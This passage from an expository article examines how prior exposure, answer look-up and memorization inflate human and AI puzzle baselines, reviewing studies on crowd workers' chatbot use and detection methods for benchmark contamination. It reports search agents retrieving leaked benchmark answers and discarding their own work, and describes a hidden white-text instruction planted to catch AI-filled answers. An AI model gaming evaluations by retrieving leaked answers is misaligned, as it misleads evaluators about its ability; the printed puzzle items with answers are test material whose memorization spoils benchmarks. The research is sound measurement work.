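|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 1.41 |
| Drop experienced people | 1.21 |
| Adjust for education | 1.25 |

Education accounts for 0.08 of the 0.44-item gap between the two groups, or less than a fifth. The rest could come from experience or from differences in ability that education does not capture. Education is a crude measure of skill at trick questions, so the true figure is probably above 1.25.

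A better variable would be each person's score on new puzzles of the same kind. Bialek and Pennycook had such scores for two of their samples, which correlated at 0.57 and 0.59 with scores on the original test. But if people learned a general method from the familiar puzzles, their scores on the new ones would rise too, and adjusting for those scores would count some of that learning as natural ability.

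### What people can report

All these methods depend on what participants remember. Workers taking the test for the second time in Meyer and colleagues' main series reported having seen about 2.5 of the three problems, so they had forgotten or overlooked roughly one in six. This may do little harm, since people who forget a puzzle have often forgotten its answer too. Workers who had seen the problems but reported seeing none scored 1.10 on average, against 1.02 for newcomers who reported seeing none. This comparison may understate the effect of earlier exposure, because weaker solvers are more likely to forget and might have scored below 1.02 without it.

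Some people report exposure that never happened. Chandler and colleagues asked participants whether they had previously done a task that involves estimating the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number far too high or too low. About 6% of those who passed the attention check said they had, compared with 22.2% of those who failed. Chandler and colleagues attributed the difference to careless answers. People who failed the check also did worse on the CRT, so excluding them because they claimed familiarity would raise the baseline, whereas excluding people who really know the puzzle tends to lower it. In the last study in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 32 of about 1,000 participants had clicked the wrong option, had seen the bat-and-ball problem only earlier in the same session, or had confused it with one of its variants.

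People who really have seen a puzzle don't always know the answer either. Of the people in that study who had met the problem before, 27.5% said they had memorised the answer. Only 63.0% of those who said this gave the correct answer, while 32.6% gave the tempting 10 cents, apparently having memorised their own mistake. A question about exposure alone would not distinguish them from people who had learned the solution.

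The wording of the question affects who counts as exposed. Stieger and Reips asked whether people had done "these tasks or any similar ones", which includes anyone who had seen a different trick question. Haigh asked about each problem separately and also whether people thought they had seen the correct answer, which is more useful for a benchmark. Bialek and Pennycook suggest also asking where people saw the problem, because a lecture or website is more likely than a research study to explain the solution.

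Researchers also have to decide how to treat people who are unsure. Haigh counted his 13 "don't know" answers as no exposure, and Bialek and Pennycook did the same with "maybe". If all 13 people had seen a problem, the exposed share would be 60.6% instead of 51.4%. Also excluding them from the bat-and-ball figures would leave 68 people with between 20 and 33 correct answers, so the score after exclusion could be anything from 29% to 49%.

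Asking before the puzzle would avoid wasting time on people who know it, but the question may suggest that the puzzle is famous and has a catch. Most of these studies therefore asked afterwards, though success or failure can then affect the answer. Meyer and colleagues point out that a problem may feel familiar because it was easy, and that people who struggle may blame its novelty. They also found that workers became more likely to report having seen a problem after doing well on the previous attempt, even compared with their own earlier reports. None of these studies compared the two orders. Asking about each puzzle straight after the answer, and before revealing the solution, at least ensures that people know which puzzle the question is about.

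Participants may also have a reason to lie. According to Chandler and colleagues, online panels often end the session for people who fail a screening question, and researchers are not expected to pay for them. If the screening question is about familiarity, an honest "yes" costs the participant the fee. Lying would distort the score more than forgetting would, because people who lie may well remember the answer. Suppose 80 people deny having seen a riddle. Of the 75 who are telling the truth, 30 (40%) solve it. The other five already know the answer and give it, which raises the score to 35 out of 80, or 44%. Researchers can reduce the temptation to lie by paying everyone and promising that the response to the screening question will not affect payment.

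## Looking the answer up during the test

Participants who have agreed to work unaided can still look up answers in another tab. Researchers used to estimate how often this happens from admissions and indirect signs, but Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had records of the behaviour itself. They asked people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study for their Prolific records too, and matched the two sets by time. This gave them 712,930 submissions, made between December 2022 and February 2026 by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT supplied or materially contributed to an answer while the person was taking the study, whether or not the study allowed it.

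Only 1.0% of submissions were assisted, and the rate did not rise detectably over the three years. Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even these 21 had help with only about 5.5% of their submissions.

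About half of the assisted submissions (52.2%) involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning, which puzzle studies also require. These made up 0.5% of all submissions, but many Prolific studies collect only opinions, so the rate must be higher among studies whose questions have right answers. If one study in ten had such questions, about 5% of submissions to those studies were assisted. The real proportion of studies with such questions is unknown because Sehgal and colleagues classified only the conversations with ChatGPT.

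The 1% estimate has other limits. It covers only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and it would miss a riddle typed into a search engine. It also covers only one platform, which has a reputation for good data. The workers had twice volunteered to share their records, and people with something to hide may have refused, though those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who accepted. Recruiting only weekly users probably raised the estimate. An AI classifier decided which conversations counted, and it agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 submissions. Its mistakes cannot have hidden much ChatGPT use, because only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any message to ChatGPT.

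### Why other estimates are higher

Sehgal and colleagues cite earlier estimates from 0% to 35%, but some results are higher. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy and recorded what participants copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something.

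| Setting | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, studies of all kinds | ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1.0% of submissions |
| Prolific, drone survey | Suspicious copying and pasting, or an admission | 8% of participants |
| Mechanical Turk, same survey | The same | 83.7% of participants |
| Prolific, one page with an open-ended question | Any copying or pasting | 45% of participants |

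The platform explains most of the gap between Xu and Malkin's two figures, since both groups took the same survey and met the same entry requirements. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of these participants may have been a few people using many accounts.

The type of task matters because chatbots save the most effort on writing. Xu and Malkin's survey had several open-ended questions, and Rilla and colleagues recorded copying only on a page that had an open-ended question. A much-quoted 2023 study estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts. That study combined a platform with poor data and a task that chatbots do well, so it is weak evidence about riddles on Prolific today. A riddle takes only one line to answer, although someone who is stuck has a good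 reason to look for help.

The 45% is so high largely because it includes anyone who copied a word to check its meaning or moved a sentence of their own. It is therefore an upper bound on chatbot use by pasting, though a chatbot plainly wrote some of the answers. In the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added checks against automated participants, and only 4.7% tried to copy or paste. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which changes mattered.

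Chance also affects these estimates, since Xu and Malkin's 8% is only four people out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 19%. In a longer version of the survey, they suspected one person out of 50. A look-up rate of a few percent is a reasonable guess for a puzzle study on Prolific, though the rate of ordinary web searches is quite uncertain. On Mechanical Turk, no estimate of unaided human performance is reliable without some way of checking for outside help.

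### The effect on a puzzle baseline

The formula for inflation, k(a − s), works for look-up as well as for memory. Here k is the share of people who look the answer up, and a and s are their accuracy with and without it. Suppose that people solve 38% of riddles unaided, as they did in the stumper study, and that look-up always succeeds:

inflation = k(1 − 0.38) = 0.62k

If 1% of participants look the answer up, the human baseline rises by 0.6 points. At 8% it rises by 5 points, and at 35% by about 22. A 22-point increase would have raised the human score from 38% to 60%, just above GPT-4's 58%, and reversed the study's result.

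These figures assume that the people who look answers up are average solvers. If only people who are stuck do so, s is zero and each percent of look-up adds a full point. However, chatbots and websites are sometimes wrong, which reduces the effect. Someone who asked GPT-4 about a stumper in 2023 would have received the right answer only 58% of the time, so a 35% look-up rate would have added 7 points. As chatbots improve, look-up raises the baseline by more, and a comparison between people and models becomes partly a comparison between models.

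Heavy look-up is unlikely to have affected the published stumper score. If 35% of participants had successfully looked up their riddle, the rest would have needed to solve only 5% of theirs to produce the overall score of 38%, yet people solved 35% in Bar-Hillel's own data. A few cases beyond those that Goldstein and colleagues replaced would hardly matter in this sample, since look-up by fewer than 9% of participants moves the score by less than its standard error of 5.6 points. The same rate of look-up would matter more with thousands of participants, because it would inflate the score by the same amount while the standard error would be smaller.

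### Admissions

Asking participants afterwards is easy and identifies some of those who looked up answers. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of Xu and Malkin's 49 participants admitted using an AI tool after being promised that their answer would not affect their pay. Another 22 denied it, although their copying and pasting looked suspicious. On Prolific, all 150 participants denied it, including the five under suspicion. Some of those five may have been honest, since Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of what anyone did.

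Embarrassment might explain the denials, and Sehgal and colleagues tested for it in a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked about a fifth of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, a method that hides individual answers. Each person sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true. For some people the list also contains the sensitive statement, so

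share who have used AI = average count with the statement − average count without it

This gave 14.2%, too close to 11.3% to show that anonymity made people more forthcoming.

Both figures look low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of the workers in a follow-up survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of these weekly users have used it on a study, as among the donors, then at least 43% of all workers have. The comparison is rough because the donors had made about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many opportunities to use it. A single classifier mistake was also enough to count someone as a user. Workers may also forget a single question they put to a chatbot two years earlier. Researchers running a puzzle study can avoid this by asking right after each riddle, but they still depend on participants to answer honestly.

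### Paste records, tabs and keystrokes

A web page can record when a participant copies text, pastes it, or switches to another tab. Xu and Malkin treated participants as suspicious if they copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or if they pasted into every open-ended answer. These rules suit long written answers, but the answer to a riddle may be as short as "she is his mother", which a participant can read on a phone and type by hand. Copying the riddle is still a useful clue, but the page can't record a participant photographing the screen.

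Tab switches are weaker evidence. Xu and Malkin tried a rule that flagged anyone who switched tabs at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, and it agreed with their main method for 79.9% of participants. Treating everyone as honest would have agreed for 76.9%, because the main method suspected only 46 of the 199 participants.

Keystroke records can show that a paragraph appeared without typing, but not whether a person worked out a four-word answer or read it elsewhere and typed it. Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in the timing of the keystrokes. Participants can also interfere with the recording. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, seven sent no keystroke data, probably because they had altered or switched off the script. Nearly a third of the 51 gave answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions, or answers unrelated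 to the question. Blocking pasting may therefore replace looked-up answers with careless ones, and lower the baseline instead of raising it.

Prolific offers a tool for detecting chatbot text, but it screens only open-ended answers. According to Sehgal and colleagues, 52.6% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which would include most answers to puzzles. Workers were paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies that expressly banned AI, so researchers' own judgement did not filter these out either.

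### Response times

Many researchers treat speed as a warning sign of chatbot use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers and 44 had noticed chatbot use. Of those 44, 28 named unusually fast completion as a signal.

By contrast, the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of looking up answers took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Looking something up takes time, particularly when the alternative is a one-line guess. A very quick correct answer to a riddle more often suggests that the person already knew it or saw the trick at once. A slow one could come from either hard thinking or a search, so response times are of little use unless researchers can compare them with times on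 an altered version of the puzzle.

### Questions that only look-up can answer

Researchers can also check for lookups by adding a question whose answer hardly anyone would know from memory but that can be found in seconds with a search, such as the year an obscure village opened its post office. Anyone who gets it right probably looked it up. The question should require a typed answer, because with four options a quarter of the people who guessed without searching would also get it right.

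The weakness of the trap is that it may not show who looked up the riddles. Someone may search for a date because it feels like a harmless fact, but still want to solve the riddles unaided. Another person may look up only the riddles because failing at them is more annoying. In the closest example from the literature on supervised tests, an experiment with Chinese university students used fake questions and unexpectedly found more cheating among supervised students than among unsupervised ones.

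Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction on the page in white text, which people cannot see but software can read. The instruction was to include the word "hazelnut", and sixteen participants (1.6%) did so. This method catches people who give the whole page to an AI tool, but misses those who type the riddle into a chatbot themselves.

When few participants look up answers, all these methods can flag more honest people than cheaters. Suppose a method catches 80% of the people who look up answers and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 1% of 1,000 participants look up answers, it flags 8 of the 10 cheaters and about 50 of the 990 honest participants, so only about one flag in seven is correct. If 35% look up answers, it flags 280 cheaters and about 33 honest participants, so about nine flags in ten are correct. On a platform like Prolific, where look-up is rare, researchers who exclude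 everyone with a suspicious record would therefore remove mostly honest people. That does little harm if those honest people are average solvers, which researchers can check by reporting the score with and without the excluded participants.

### Supervised sessions

Supervision, or proctoring, means watching participants in person, by webcam or through their screens. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and adds an experiment. The largest body of data it describes is a meta-analysis of 49 studies, in which unsupervised people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on average. Of the features the meta-analysis examined, only whether people could find the answers online reliably changed the size of this gap. The stakes for participants made no significant difference.

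A randomised study of 295 American adults in the same review shows the pattern most clearly. Unsupervised participants scored higher than supervised ones on tasks with searchable answers, such as knowledge questions, but did no better on reasoning tasks without searchable answers. They had little at stake, so people will evidently look things up even for very small rewards.

In their own experiment, Scherrer and colleagues recruited 226 people in Germany through Prolific and tested their reasoning, short-term memory, speed and ability to come up with many ideas. They randomly split the 149 participants who were willing to be filmed, recording 74 by webcam and leaving 75 unobserved. The other 77 had refused filming. Supervision had no significant overall effect on scores. The recordings showed three of the 74 cheating (4%), for instance by photographing the screen or reading solutions from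 a phone.

That low figure doesn't settle how common look-up is in a puzzle study. The 74 participants knew they were being filmed, and the camera faced them, so it could not record a search in another window. With three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%. The test also had no knowledge questions, which are the easiest to look up, and Scherrer and colleagues name this as a gap.

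Psychologists usually class riddles as reasoning tasks. Scherrer and colleagues are optimistic about unsupervised reasoning tests because test takers can't search the web for an unpublished pattern of shapes. But a famous riddle is as easy to look up as a fact, so for this purpose it belongs with the knowledge questions. A web search won't turn up the answer to a newly written puzzle, though a chatbot may solve it.

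Supervision can also change scores for other reasons. In the experiment, filmed participants did slightly better on reasoning than the others, though not significantly, perhaps because they concentrated harder. A gap between supervised and unsupervised groups can therefore reflect effort as well as look-up. For puzzles, the cleanest arrangement is still a room without phones, like the one used for *The Riddle Riddle*, but it restricts the sample to people who live nearby. A simpler step, which costs nothing, is to ask people not to use AI. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked came under suspicion, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked. That difference is small enough to be chance.

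### Models that find the published answers

Look-up by a model is easier to study because its software can log every search and every page it opens. In the Scale AI study *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined three systems from Perplexity, a firm whose chatbots search the web before answering. They gave the systems Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, and two other benchmarks. They then checked the logs for copies of each benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

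The systems found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In some logs the system wrote that it had found the official answer and dropped its own calculation. Each system was 10 to 20 points more accurate on the Humanity's Last Exam questions for which it had found a copy.

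Those questions might already have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. This is small compared with the gain from searching in general, which roughly tripled one system's score, but the leading models on such exams are sometimes only a point or two apart.

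The total effect is probably larger than half a point, because the answers were also available elsewhere. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. The drop may be due to the loss of later pages that repeat or discuss the questions, but the filter also removes legitimate sources and relies on dates that some pages lack. Systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page in these mid-2025 tests, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

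Wang and colleagues matched addresses too, but they also checked what the pages contained. They count three degrees of leakage, and the most serious is a page that shows both the question and its answer. Across six medical benchmarks, the rate of these answer leaks for Tongyi Deep Research ranged from 1% on MedXpertQA to 24% on MedMCQA. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian entrance exams, which revision websites copy freely, and public riddles probably resemble them. On MedMCQA, the system was right 19% of the time just before it found a page with the answer and 79% of the time just after, though the 19% counts steps where it had no answer yet as wrong.

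The leaks had less effect on the total score. The system answered about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly and 85% of the others. If it would have done equally well on both without the leaks, they raised the score by 0.24 × (0.95 − 0.85), or about 2.5 points. The true figure may be higher, because the system probably searched longest on difficult questions and so found the most leaks there.

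Leakage can be frequent and still inflate a score very little. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so searching added only 2 points, including any gain from leaked answers. In the formula, k was large but a − s was tiny. A count of leaks alone would have made the score look far less trustworthy than it was. If a model had the same leakage rate on riddles it could not solve unaided, leaks would account for most of its score.

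### Blocking the sources

Developers now often restrict search during tests, to varying degrees. *MiroThinker* (2025), a report on an openly available research system, describes blocking only Hugging Face. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a tool that gives models web access, excludes benchmark pages with reference answers from both the search results and the pages a model can open. Filtering the results matters because a page's preview may already contain the answer.

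*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader filter, which covers known hosting sites, any address that contains a benchmark's name, and the model's own search queries. It counts a leak only when a search or address is suspicious and a language model judges that the page closely matches the question. In some of the leaks it found, models read the logs of earlier systems that had taken the same test, so publishing logs for openness can itself spread the answers.

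Blocking a list of sites would do little to stop a model from finding the answers to old riddles, which appear on joke pages, teachers' blogs and forums that have no connection with any benchmark. A date filter would fail too, because the answers were online long before the benchmark existed. *Search2Skill* (2026), a study of models that learn reusable methods from the web, uses a rule better suited to the problem and discards any page that contains the original question. A page that tells the same riddle in other words could still get through the filter.

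Researchers could also let the model search and give no marks for any question on which it found the published answer. This would remove any benefit from a leak, but it would also penalize the model on questions it could have solved itself. If a model finds the answers to 10 of 100 questions and would have solved six of them anyway, it loses six points. Leaving those 10 questions out of the score avoids that penalty, provided they are about as difficult as the rest.

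The strictest option is to remove web access. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) does this on the grounds that published solutions would turn the problems into retrieval exercises. For professional exams this is a drawback, since looking up a tax rule is part of the job. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) tested models on Japanese financial certification exams and found that most scored higher with web access because they could retrieve knowledge they lacked. Riddles require no research, so turning search off has no such drawback, and it puts the model under the same rule as people who aren't allowed to look things up. Researchers who test a model with search on should compare it with people who also had a search engine.

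## Testing whether a model has stored a puzzle

A model without a search tool can still answer puzzles it memorized in training. Researchers check whether the training text contains the puzzles if they can get it, and otherwise look for signs of memorization in the model's output. Neither method is conclusive.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training text for runs of words from the puzzle. Researchers cut the puzzle into all its overlapping sequences of n words, called n-grams, and calculate

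overlap = sequences also found in the training text / all sequences in the puzzle

The bat-and-ball problem can be worded like this: *A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The ball costs a dollar less than the bat. How much does the ball cost?* This version has 23 words, and so 16 sequences of eight consecutive words. An exact copy in the training text gives an overlap of 100%. If a website had changed the bat to a banana and the ball to an apple, the solution and answer would be the same, but the overlap would be zero because the longest run of unchanged words is six. Checking shorter sequences would catch this copy, but it would also match unrelated pages that contain "how much does the".

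Searching training data for matching word sequences misses translations, which share none with the original. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, cite work in which training on a translated benchmark raised a model's score and the usual detection methods missed it. Researchers can instead search by meaning, using software to find the most similar training passages and a language model to judge whether they are rewordings.

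Both kinds of search need the training data, which most developers keep private. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) point out in *Data Contamination Quiz* that even with access, the comparison is resource-intensive and the results are approximate. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 compared only three 50-character pieces of each test item with the training text, which can miss copies and flag text that isn't a copy. Exact copies are easier to find if the benchmark's makers put a unique marker string in their files, but a riddle on a joke page won't have that marker. Someone also has to read each match, because a page may give the riddle without its answer.

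### Completing a partial puzzle

Outsiders can test the model itself. In the partial-completion test, researchers show the model the first part of a puzzle, often 40%, let it continue, and compare the result with the real ending. A common score, ROUGE-L, uses the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words, the real ending m words and the model's ending n words, the balanced form of the score is

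overlap = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose a published riddle reads: *Alex is a blood relative of Bobbie. Bobbie is a blood relative of Charlie. Alex is not a blood relative of Charlie. How is that?* Researchers would show the model the first 10 of the riddle's 25 words, ending at "Bobbie is a". A model that had stored the riddle could write the other 15 words and score 1. A model that had never been trained on it might write "blood relative of Charlie. Is Alex a blood relative of Charlie?" Ten of these 11 words match the original in order, so the score is (2 × 10) / (15 + 11), or 0.77. The model could reach that score by copying the pattern of the first sentence and continuing the alphabet. Its answer would fail exact match, a stricter measure that counts only endings reproduced word for word.

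Researchers have asked models to finish benchmark items since at least 2023. This version of the test comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which used mathematics problems rather than riddles (the later study of Chinese sayings by Hu and colleagues has nearly the same title). Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with Meta's Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, an old public set, and on a version of LiveMathBench that came out in May 2025, after the models.

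| Problems restored exactly | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text. Llama did so for 2.4%, and Qwen scored only 2% on LiveMathBench. Qwen probably could not have answered half of MATH-500 this way without having stored much of it.

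The table also shows why researchers should cut the text early. With 80% shown, both models restored 5% of the new problems exactly, presumably because little was left to guess. Overlap scores need even more care, because they were still about 27 to 30 out of 100 on new problems with only 40% shown, and they could be far higher for a repetitive riddle like the one about Alex. Researchers therefore need to test new riddles of the same type to measure the score that guessing alone would produce.

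False negatives are a bigger problem. Given the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base, a model trained only to continue text, restored the rest for 27.4% of the problems. Qwen3-14B, the version with further training, did so for 0.8%. Yet both models solved 74.0% of the problems when given the full text. The further training probably made the model less likely to continue a text word for word, and is unlikely to have erased the problems.

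Golchin and Surdeanu have more direct evidence, because they controlled some of the training data. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, then asked the models to complete 100 of those items. The models completed at most one in each set. Developers also add filters to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text, and these can block completions a model could otherwise produce.

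In reinforcement learning, a model's answers earn rewards, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why Qwen models trained this way improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady gains, so they concluded that random rewards had helped the models retrieve stored answers. This is plausible, but long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500's competition problems in other ways besides being new. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored 72.2% on plain MATH-500 problems but only 50.6% when the same problems came in a chat format, so some of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format.

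### Measuring how predictable the text is

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of its tokens, including odd ones that would be hard to guess. Likelihood tests look for this effect. Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the least probable tokens, since common words are easy to predict in any text. If E is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and |E| is their number, then

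Min-K% Prob = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it), summed over the tokens in E

A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. For a ten-token text and a k of 20, the score is the average log probability of the two least probable tokens. If their probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10, the score is (ln 0.20 + ln 0.10) / 2 = −1.96, compared with −4.61 if they are 0.02 and 0.005.

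The test needs the model's token probabilities, so Samuel and colleagues could run it on two Llama models but not on GPT-4 or Claude 3. They point out that the original paper gives no threshold for calling a text contaminated. This is a particular problem for riddles because they are short: a 25-token riddle leaves only five tokens to average. A riddle in plain, repetitive English will also score high whether or not it was in the training data, and a riddle may score low if the model was trained on a different wording.

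Later evaluations have been discouraging. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Min-K% Prob and similar tests scored an item the model had trained on above one it hadn't in about 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The tests did worse after the model had further training.

Samuel and colleagues compared five detection methods, including Min-K% Prob, a completion test and the quiz described below. The strongest correlation between any two was 0.32. They also trained a Llama 2 model on known shares of six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with longer worked solutions. None of the five methods tracked how much of each benchmark the model had seen. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but there is no sign in the later results that the problem has gone away.

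### Picking out the original wording

The contamination quiz tests whether a model can recognise a benchmark item, which is easier than reproducing it. In Golchin and Surdeanu's version, GPT-4 rewrites each item with synonyms, keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The tested model then sees the original, three rewordings and a "none of these" option, and must choose the wording that appears in the dataset. Researchers only need to be able to send the model prompts. Because the model replies with a single letter, filters against copyrighted text rarely interfere.

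The main complication is that models favour some positions in a list. When Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 100 questions with four rewordings and no original, it chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. If the original had been at A, the model would have received credit for its habit. They therefore place the original only in positions that the model rarely chooses, try each of these in turn, and report the highest score. For a lower estimate they subtract the remaining bias:

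corrected score = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the share of questions on which the model chose the original, and b is the share on which it chose the same position when no original was there.

The quiz identified 70% to 87% of the items that Golchin and Surdeanu had trained their own models on, compared with 0% to 1% for completion, and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of the untrained items. OpenAI had included nearly all of the training portion of GSM8K in GPT-4's training data, and the quiz identified 79% of a sample from that portion, compared with 2% for completion.

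Samuel and colleagues got much weaker results. After they trained their model on two entire benchmarks, its quiz accuracy rose from 29% to 33% on one and from 33% to 38% on the other. Guessing would give 25% on either. Their training data kept the questions but changed the answers, so the quiz may work best when a model has trained on the exact text.

They also suspect that the quiz produces false positives. Replacing words with synonyms often makes a sentence awkward, and a model might choose the original because it is better written. Golchin and Surdeanu's low error rate on untrained items is evidence against this, at least for their English datasets. The rewordings may be worse in other languages. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), an evaluation of models across many languages, found that contamination estimates for the same dataset differed widely between languages, and suggested poor rewordings as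 one cause.

### Russian quiz questions and their translations

In *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) applied the quiz to puzzles. Their benchmark has 2,061 questions from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian game that began on television in the 1970s. In one, vapour trails and shell bursts in a wartime sky form an unpleasant "picture", and players must say which word "picture" has replaced. The answer is "melody", because the trails look like the lines of a musical stave and the bursts like notes.

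At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.7% on the Russian originals and 76.0% on English translations. To test whether it had stored the originals, Ismayilzada and colleagues used the 580 questions it answered correctly in Russian but not in English. They first gave Gemini a quiz whose options were three rewordings of each question and "none of the above". Gemini chose A 187 times, B 60 times, C 47 times and "none" 273 times, and gave 13 invalid replies. They then put the original at B or C at random and ran the quiz three times. Gemini picked the original on 72%, 73% and 74% of the questions.

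Ismayilzada and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from guessing. The position correction gives a stricter comparison. With no original present, Gemini chose B or C on an average of (60 + 47) / (2 × 580) = 9% of questions each. The corrected score is then

(0.73 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.70

Position bias therefore explains very little of the result, but awkward rewordings could explain more. When all the wordings were rewordings, Gemini still chose one 294 times out of 580, so its choices often reflected something other than memory. A quiz on newly written questions would have shown how often Gemini picks the original wording when it cannot have seen it.

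Even if Gemini had stored most of these questions, that would not explain its advantage in Russian. Ismayilzada and colleagues did not run the quiz on the questions that Gemini answered correctly in both languages. If Gemini recognised 73% of those too, recognition would be no more common among the questions on which Russian helped.

Translation may also have removed clues. Ismayilzada and colleagues discarded 799 questions that depended on Russian language or culture, and human reviewers removed 282 more for this and other faults, but some remained. One asks for a single term that describes both a device used in films and "Barbarossa", and the expected answer is "close-up". In Russian, *plan* means both a camera shot and a plan, so the term for a close-up, literally "large plan", also describes Germany's Operation Barbarossa. The English term has no such double meaning, so a model could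 do better on the Russian version without having seen it before.

Ismayilzada and colleagues say that three leading open-weight models lack the Russian advantage, but in their own results one of them, GLM-5, scores 44.3% in Russian and 37.2% in English. Either contamination or clues lost in translation would produce such a gap, so the scores of other models do not show which is responsible.

The choice of the 580 questions may also have exaggerated the gap. The researchers seem to have selected them by exact match with the reference answer, because under the more lenient scoring Gemini got fewer than 580 English questions wrong at its medium and high settings. If so, some of the English "failures" were probably correct answers in different words.

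### Taking away the evidence

The missing-information test checks whether a model has stored a puzzle's answer, whereas the earlier tests check for its wording. Researchers remove information that the solution needs and see whether the model still gives the published answer. For example, without its second sentence, the bat-and-ball problem gives only the total price of $1.10, so the ball could cost any amount below that. A model that still replies "5 cents" did not work that out from the text. The test is stronger when researchers contradict the information instead of removing it, because the puzzle then has a different correct answer for the model to find.

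Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tried deletion on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, 16 on average, and asks the solver to translate others. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, "is". Without that example, two of the questions lose a word they need. For each example, Majmudar and Filatova counted

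damage = number of questions that need a word found only in that example

In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example had a damage score above zero. The researchers made two versions of each of these puzzles, one without its most damaging example and one without a randomly chosen example. They then told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if the examples were not enough.

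The models rarely abstained. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini on six and Claude on 30, and in many of these cases the same model had also abstained before the deletion. Average scores on the puzzles they attempted fell by only 1.8 to 8.6 points after the most damaging deletion. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on an altered version as on the original, even though it had judged that version unsolvable when shown the original and its answers. It scored better on seven of them, including a Cherokee puzzle on which its score rose from 70% to 90%.

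These results are weaker evidence of stored answers than they appear, because each score covers a whole puzzle. If a puzzle has ten questions and a deletion damages two that the model had already got wrong, the deletion cannot lower the model's score. Recall also doesn't explain the improvements, since the model could have used a stored answer on the original puzzle too. Each model attempted each version only once, so the seven gains may be due to chance. Testing for stored answers requires separate scores for the damaged questions.

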